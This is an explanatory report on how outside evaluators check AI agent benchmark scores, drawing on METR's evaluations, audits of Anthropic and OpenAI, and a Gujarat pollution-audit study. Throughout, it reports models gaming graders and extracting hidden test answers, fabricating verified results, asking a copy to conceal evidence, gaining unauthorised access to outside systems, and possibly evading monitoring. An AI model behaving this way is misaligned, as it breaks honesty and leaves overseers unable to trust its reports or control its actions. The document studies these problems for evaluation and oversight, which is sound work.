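Outside testers tend to get scores within a few points of the company's, on agent tasks as well as exams, when they run the same model on the same tasks with a similar setup. When CAIS ran three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro in OpenAI's own scaffold, all three results were within 4 points of OpenAI's figures. Deliberate misreporting therefore seems uncommon, at least among large developers whose results others can easily rerun.

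Gaps of 15 points or more appeared when the product, the computing power or the tasks changed. New tasks can widen the gap the most, because they remove any benefit from choosing easy tasks or tuning the agent to familiar ones. An independent score from the wrong version or kind of task can be a worse guide than the company's, so a buyer who sees such a gap should first check whether both testers used the same version of the agent, and then whether the outside test resembles the buyer's own work.

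The office agent's 95% is more like the early web-agent scores than the GPQA results. The agent's seller picked the customers, and nobody else can rerun the tasks. A drop of 20 or 30 points in an independent test would not be surprising.

The comparisons so far cover an unusual group of products, because outsiders tend to test famous models and surprising claims. The surprising claims may be less accurate than most, but the makers of famous models also know that somebody will check their figures, which a small company selling an office agent has much less reason to expect. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights, and only 8 include any evaluation by a third party. In 22, the developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, so an apparent lead over a rival may come from differences in testing.

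## Whether the agent earned its score

A company and an outside tester can agree on a success rate that is wrong, because an agent can sometimes pass the grader's check without doing the task. Suppose one of the office agent's 400 tasks was to compile this month's sales report, and the grader checked only for a file with the right name and date in a shared folder. An agent that copied last month's report and changed the date would pass, and it would pass again if an independent laboratory reran the task with the same grader.

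Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives the definitions that NIST's CAISI uses. "Evaluation cheating" is when a model exploits a gap between what the testers want a task to measure and how they built it, so that its success is no longer a valid measurement. "Solution contamination" is when the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. "Grader gaming" is when it exploits a flaw in the automated scoring to get a high score without fulfilling the task's purpose, as with the copied sales report.

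Solution contamination happens during the test, when an agent finds a published answer online or in a file that the testers left within reach. It can therefore affect a benchmark released after the model, even though that benchmark can't have been in the model's training data. In an experiment cited in NIST's *Background*, scores fell by about 15% after Scale AI, which also evaluates models, blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks. Cursor's restrictions on internet access had a similar effect on SWE-bench Pro scores.

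CAISI's definition of cheating depends on the evaluator's intent. A model can cheat without breaking any rule in its instructions, so the label doesn't imply dishonesty. Applying it requires a judgment about what the test represents. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug and applies it has done good work. On SWE-bench Verified, the same behaviour is cheating because the old bugs stand in for new ones that nobody has fixed yet. A buyer needs to know whether the shortcut would also work on the real job.

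CAISI used a language model to search its old logs for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on one security benchmark, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal set of security tasks. The search may have missed other cases. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess answers at least once, and none succeeded.

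The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and benchmarks have weaknesses well beyond the loopholes these models found. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* describes how UC Berkeley researchers got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the report. The model cheated so often that METR could not say how capable it was.

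METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR runs the agent on a set of software tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a ten-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so the agent may need only minutes for such a task.

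METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task prohibits. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. On one task it obtained information about hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden material that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
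|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, 270 hours is almost seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

Each method makes a different assumption about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed every time, which underrates the agent if it could have solved some of the tasks properly. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Discarding them assumes it would have done about as well as on its other attempts at tasks of similar length. For several of the most informative long tasks, METR had no other attempts to use, which is why the interval is so wide.

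The same choice would affect the office agent's 95%. If an auditor found that 40 of the 380 successes came from shortcuts, the rate would be 85% with those counted as failures (340 of 400) and 94% with them discarded (340 of 360). If the agent took shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, the 94% would be less reassuring than it looks, because discarding those attempts would also remove much of the hard work from the test. A success rate can change by no more than the share of disputed attempts, but a few extra successes on the longest tasks can raise a time horizon far beyond the length of any task in the test.

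METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated them, and 270 hours is well outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also believes the scaffold's prompts and the task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's usual rules, but for these reasons it is not a safe minimum with the cheating removed.

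The problem was less severe with earlier models. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith reports that counting the cheating attempts as successes raised GPT-5.4's time horizon from 5.7 hours to 13, a factor of about 2.3. The same change multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate by at least 24.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, so the independent evaluation relied partly on the company's own figures.

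### What OpenAI published

On the day of METR's report, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Two weeks later, OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gave the score as 88.8%, or 91.9% with several agents working in parallel. It also announced a record of 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, though its results table gives 52.7%. Neither post mentions cheating when it presents these results.

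OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, summarises METR's finding and links to the full report, but leaves out all three time horizons. OpenAI suggests that the cheating may come from better instruction following and from training that makes the model more persistent. The card also discloses that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results during OpenAI's internal use. In one case, the model wrote in a research draft that an equation had been "computed and verified", when its script had only inserted the known answer.

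Cheating also varied with the test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than its predecessors on METR's tasks, but the system card reports that it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. A cheating rate from one test therefore can't be assumed to apply to another.

OpenAI disclosed the problem, but a customer who compared the launch scores would not have seen it. METR's finding doesn't show that the 88.8% was inflated, because METR used different tasks and a different scaffold. Checking for inflation would require the logs of the Terminal-Bench runs.

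### What the logs can show

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution (including the agent's reasoning) and outputs. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply some of the instructions and settings. Without the full instructions, an auditor can't tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one.

With a complete log, an auditor can test three inferences that people commonly draw from a benchmark score. One is that a high score means the agent has the ability being tested and a low score means it doesn't. Shortcuts make scores too high, but other errors make them too low. For example, a scoring bug in one of METR's sets of tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

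Even an agent with the ability a benchmark tests may not be useful in real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. The rejected code may have fixed the bug, but it wasn't good enough to use.

A capable agent is not necessarily safe to deploy. A coding agent that fails because of a small typing error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project, and readers can tell the two apart only from the log.

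#### Errors in the airline test

The airline section of tau-bench fails some submissions that should pass and passes some that should fail. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 agents, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. They gave two language models the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the submission should pass. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

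Of the 25 flawed tasks, nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times out of five, from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original test had understated it by nearly half. The flawed tasks made up half of the test, so the agents' average pass^5 on them must have been 1.6%.

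The 40% could still be too high. The search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was better suited to finding unfair failures than undeserved passes. The agent in Zhu and colleagues' study that gave only empty replies does the same thing every time, so it would have a pass^5 of 38% on the original tasks, well above the 20.8% average of the 13 real agents.

The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar pass^5 scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Real customers might push for refunds much more often than the simulated ones, so an airline that chose between these agents on the score alone could lose a lot of money.

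#### Objections to log analysis

One objection is that only the outcome matters, so an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success may not be repeated if the surroundings change slightly. The objection is stronger in live testing. A customer who wanted a meeting moved has little reason to care how the agent did it, provided that the meeting moved and nothing else went wrong. But the customer has good reason to care if a live success is false, as with the copied sales report.

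Better benchmarks would help, but testers can't foresee every shortcut, and more capable agents are likely to find more of them.

The objection about cost and accuracy is harder to dismiss. Logs can run to millions of words, so testers need language models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the original task, and cheaper than running the agent again. They recommend that people check a sample of the model's labels, preferably on logs that were not used to write the labelling rules.

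### Checking individual passes

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested how many recorded passes hold up under closer examination. They took public leaderboard runs of five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which included 180 passes. They also ran five agents on Agents' Last Exam and examined 84 passes there. A pass counted as trusted only if it cleared four checks:

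- The benchmark's own grader gives the same result when it runs again on the saved output.
- The log shows where the answer came from, such as a calculation or a file the agent read.
- The agent's final report doesn't contain a serious false claim.
- The result stays the same when the agent does the task five times.

| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 180 | 84 |
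| Failed the regrading check | 24 | 34 |
| Failed the check on the answer's origin | 19 | 31 |
| Failed the check for false claims | 12 | 7 |
| Failed the repetition check | 68 | 20 |
| Cleared all four | 76 (42.2%) | 19 (22.6%) |

A pass can fail more than one check, so the failures add up to more than the number of rejected passes.

The most common reason for rejecting a Terminal-Bench pass was that the agent did not repeat it, which can happen even when the pass was honest. The 42.2% therefore does not mean that agents cheated on the other 57.8%. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 66% chance (0.9^4) of passing four more times after its first pass, so the repetition check would reject about a third of its passes even if it earned every one. Only 19 of the 180 passes, or 11%, failed the check on where the answer came from, and some of those failed because there was nothing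 to trace.

On Agents' Last Exam, that check rejected 37% of the passes. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst. Of the 97 tasks they could regrade, passed or failed, the researchers found no legitimate source for its answers in 49, compared with 10 for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had announced a record on this benchmark at launch. The study used 108 public tasks and its own setup, so it can't show how much of OpenAI's score the model earned, but it is a reason to ask for the logs.

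On Terminal-Bench, none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 19 passes failed the check on where the answer came from, though only two passed all four checks. This is mildly reassuring about the model's launch score on an earlier version of the benchmark. But the check traces answers such as numbers, so it would miss code written only to pass the tests.

Regrading also found mistakes that had hurt agents. On Agents' Last Exam, one or two recorded failures per agent turned out to be passes.

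#### How far to trust the detectors

Regrading and repetition are the more dependable checks because they follow fixed rules. Together they rejected 90 of the 104 untrusted passes on Terminal-Bench. The other two checks rely partly on a language model's judgment. Sediqin and colleagues reviewed the 49 cases against GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and agreed with all of them, so the check seems to produce few false positives.

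To test how much the check misses, the researchers planted correct answers in runs it had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a program had written into the output. An agent that hides an invented number in a short program would therefore usually escape detection.

Even the fixed rules can give odd results. One of the 19 trusted passes on Agents' Last Exam scored full marks in the recorded run and zero in all five repeats, but it cleared the repetition check because the repeats agreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of repeated runs, and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another. Five runs are evidently too few to measure precisely how often results change.

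Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested a different set of detectors by giving agents a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. They recorded each error. Sometimes the calculator gave 29 when the answer was 30, and the model carried on with 30 without using the calculator again or mentioning the mistake. A detector that looked for repeated calculations labeled the result as unchecked. The label was correct by the detector's rule, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model had missed the error.

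Human reviewers often disagreed with the detector's labels for whether an agent had verified its work. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Formatting also caused errors. In a chemistry test, one model left out the required answer line in 25 of 840 runs, but in 17 of those it stated the correct value elsewhere in its reply. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each automatic label with the evidence behind it and any human correction. An auditor of the office agent could then read the passages that led a detector to reject a success, instead of subtracting every flagged task from the 380.

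## What outside evaluators examine

Outside checks differ in which errors they can detect. An auditor who reads the office agent's logs can find false successes among the 380, but can't tell from the logs of one trial that the company ran three others and announced the best.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | Errors it can expose | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a public test | The agent, the tasks and the grader | A misreported score, an undisclosed setting, a lucky run | Faulty tasks, a lenient grader |
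| Running a private test | The agent and tasks the company hasn't seen | Tuning to familiar tasks | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Reading logs | The full record of each attempt | Shortcuts, false successes, harmful actions | Anything in attempts whose logs are missing |
| Inspecting internal records | Task lists, exclusion rules, unpublished results, interviews with staff | Selective reporting | Whatever nobody wrote down or handed over |
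| Auditing the whole argument | The company's reasoning and the evidence for each step | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Evidence that the company falsified |

### Repeated and private tests

Rerunning a public test can show that gross misreporting is unlikely, as CAIS's rerun of SWE-Bench Pro did for OpenAI's scores, but the rerun includes any broken tasks in the original test.

Evaluators can run private tests on a company's safeguards as well as on its agents. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the other, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and also found new vulnerabilities. Even if a test like this finds nothing, an attacker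 with more time or skill might still succeed.

Private tests can also miss behaviour that appears only outside them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and worries that later models might misbehave less visibly because they have learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks testing a model before release can't rule that out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Tests of the office agent could miss problems for a more ordinary reason, since a laboratory's invented customers may write clearer requests than real ones.

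### Logs

A company with millions of logs has to decide which ones to search and what to search for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that went wrong at this stage. Anthropic was looking for security tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An AI agent searched roughly 141,000 logs, and Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

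The search had missed a set of logs. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Preparing for the outside check therefore exposed the error before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million logs. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million logs, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity. The search could still have missed an incident if its log contained none of the signs used in the first pass, or if Claude misread it.

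An auditor of the office agent could check for missing logs by comparing the number of logs with a task count from another source. If the seller bills by the task, for example, its invoices should show how many tasks customers set.

### Internal records

Outside evaluators with access to internal records can check whether a company's public wording fairly summarizes what it knows. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that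 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it would have passed a simple fact-check. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. The office agent's seller could mislead buyers in a similar way by announcing a true result of 95% when its records also contained trials at 84%, 86% and 88%.

METR has asked for several kinds of records. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the redactions and the argument, and finds that the report generally presents its evidence clearly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) drew on material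 that included a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Being able to ask questions is valuable because outsiders can't request documents they don't know exist.

Even an auditor with full access can't read records that nobody kept. If the office agent's seller never counted abandoned tasks, only the seller's staff or customers could say how common they were.

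### The whole argument

A company can report every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that the numbers don't support. To check the conclusion, an evaluator breaks the argument into steps, examines the evidence for each one and looks for possibilities that the company overlooked.

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Some of its evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. And its argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating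 any field.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An announcement that METR had endorsed Anthropic's conclusion would therefore have been true but would have omitted most of the review's findings.

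Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. One is that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports this with four claims, which cover experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, the training process and the results of alignment tests. In each of the four, it rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

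Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose each would miss severe misalignment half the time. All four would miss it about 6% of the time if they fail independently, but that figure could be as high as 50% if they share a blind spot. An evaluator who checked each piece of evidence only separately would overlook the shared blind spot.

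### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of the safety and security claims made by developers of the most advanced AI, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires deep, secure access to non-public information, so even a careful rerun of a public benchmark would not qualify.

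The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses more of the company's risks as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, would require still less trust, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

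The same kind of check can give more or less assurance depending on who selects the evidence. If the office agent's seller picks 60 logs for the auditor to read, the auditor has to trust the selection. Drawing 60 at random from the seller's own system avoids this, though the auditor still has to trust that the system contains every log.

Readers of a published assessment often can't tell how much its evaluators took on trust. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments use only public information and products. These rarely show a test's exact conditions, whether its results would hold elsewhere, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. When a company grants deeper access, a private contract usually sets the terms, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate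 AI, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their criticism also applies to their own field.

They recommend a standard report that states the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They also want findings to expire when their assumptions stop being true, because a change to an AI system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. For example, if the office agent's seller replaced the model in April, an audit from March would no longer support a claim about the product on sale.

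### METR's access and its right to publish

METR has recently worked under several sets of terms, and each gave the public a different amount of evidence.

OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning for its evaluation. It also answered a questionnaire and told METR about misbehaviour during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR did not consider the evaluation's headline result robust, but it found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. An evaluator with access only to the public product couldn't have drawn that second conclusion.

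METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says in a footnote that both sides informally understood this approval as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

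If a company can block publication of an outside evaluation, a favourable report is weaker evidence, even if the company never uses that right. The company might have blocked the report if the findings had been damning, so readers can't know whether reassuring reports are published more often than alarming ones.

#### The October review

METR had narrower access for its next assessment of Anthropic's misalignment argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

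The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. The conclusion is therefore short-lived, because a more capable model could raise the risk even with the same safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. They had private access to examples missing from the public version, which made them less confident in Anthropic's safeguards and led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

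#### Access like an employee's

On October 15, five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says the team has six people. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment staff, and they have company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

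Under the announcement, Anthropic can still withhold information, including material that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive material such as details of computing power and training. The terms METR described in November were broader and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them.

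#### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. A small team worked on it for 11 weeks between August and October, so most of the work predated the announcement of employee-like access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined computing and staffing data, employee surveys and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

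METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

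METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind the acceleration estimate. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's high-level conclusions about risk. METR could freely publish those conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

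METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. By November that year, METR had what it called unprecedented access to data on Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of the evidence behind its conclusions than in the earlier report.

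Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That reading may be right about the direction of the evidence, but METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were still very uncertain. Readers who can't see the material have no good way to judge how much of the estimate comes from data and how much from METR's interpretation.

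### Whether the evidence should be public

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that talk of auditing was premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted method for verifying it. Cotra contends that neither exists for the risk of people losing control of AI. Companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on those benchmarks.

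Cotra wants outside evaluators to work more like scientists, by proposing hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could use the evidence to reach their own conclusions on difficult questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgment.

Cotra expects three benefits:

- AI companies could learn in detail how their competitors manage risk and try the same methods. Legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share this privately.
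- Scientists outside the industry could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster development.
- Other experts could tell which evaluators were competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Anthropic agrees that it should be publicly accountable but argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Brundage and colleagues also argue that transparency alone can't produce well-founded trust, since many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They suggest that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to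 regulators.

Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason for secrecy in that assessment than in most, because METR was studying what makes AI research faster. A complete report might have helped competitors speed up, and faster development is one of Cotra's worries. The reason applies much less to evidence about how well a company monitors its agents, which competitors could use to make their own agents safer.

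Deep access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds a company's secrets becomes a target. In August, METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Under Anthropic's position, the public has to trust the judgment of METR's experts, who could be wrong. Even partial evidence lets outsiders reach their own conclusions. Anthropic had stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had not seen the unredacted November assessment but concluded from the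 public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra would have had no basis for disagreeing if the public had seen only a statement that METR considered the risk low.

Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, includes an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as the investigators could. METR could not say the same of the November assessment, because the public version lacks most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative.

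### From risk to product reliability

These reviews examined claims that an AI company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Full audits of claims that an agent does its job are rarer, and for most products in the AI Agent Index, the developers disclosed no outside testing. Brundage and colleagues, however, include errors from unreliable performance among the risks that auditors should examine, so their proposal would cover an agent that sends confidential emails to the wrong people.

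Reliability claims are in some ways easier to audit than claims about catastrophic risk. An auditor can check a random sample of the hundreds of past events behind a success rate, but a catastrophe may never have happened, so auditing a risk claim means judging an argument about what might happen. Suppose the auditor of the office agent samples 60 of the 380 recorded successes and finds that 3 were false. The best estimate is then that 5% of the 380, or 19, were false, which would lower the success rate from 95% to about 90%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. The auditor should also regrade the 20 recorded failures, since the grader may have marked some successes as failures.

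Cotra's objection that there are no settled standards is also weaker here. People can agree on whether a meeting was moved to a time when all four participants are free. It is harder to agree on whether a problem was solved when the customer doesn't reply, so the auditor has to examine the seller's definition of "solved" before counting cases.

Auditors of risk claims should look for different errors than auditors of office agents. A company that wants to show its model is not dangerous benefits when a poor scaffold hides what the model can do, so the auditor should try to get better performance out of the model. When a company is selling an office agent, it benefits if the test hides what the agent can't do, so the auditor should look for abandoned tasks and for work that staff quietly finished.

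The office agent's logs contain customers' emails and calendars, which the seller has no right to publish. But without revealing them, the auditor can report how many tasks customers set, how many the seller excluded and how many successes were upheld on regrading. These totals would hardly help a competitor build a better agent, so the seller would need a different reason for redacting them than the one Anthropic gave METR.

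## Who pays evaluators and who corrects their mistakes

The seller is the obvious candidate to pay the auditor who regrades the office agent's 380 successes. An auditor the seller chose and paid would still be a third party. The best evidence on how accurate such auditors are comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Usually the plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules look strict: audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm can audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that file false reports can lose their right to audit.

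Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this arrangement against a reformed one in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants under the usual arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

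The two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual arrangement. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
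- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. The true share was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The reforms cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants in the reformed group then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants reduced it most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations.

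Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that firms still reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them and somebody checked their readings. The difference therefore didn't come from better firms joining the reformed group.

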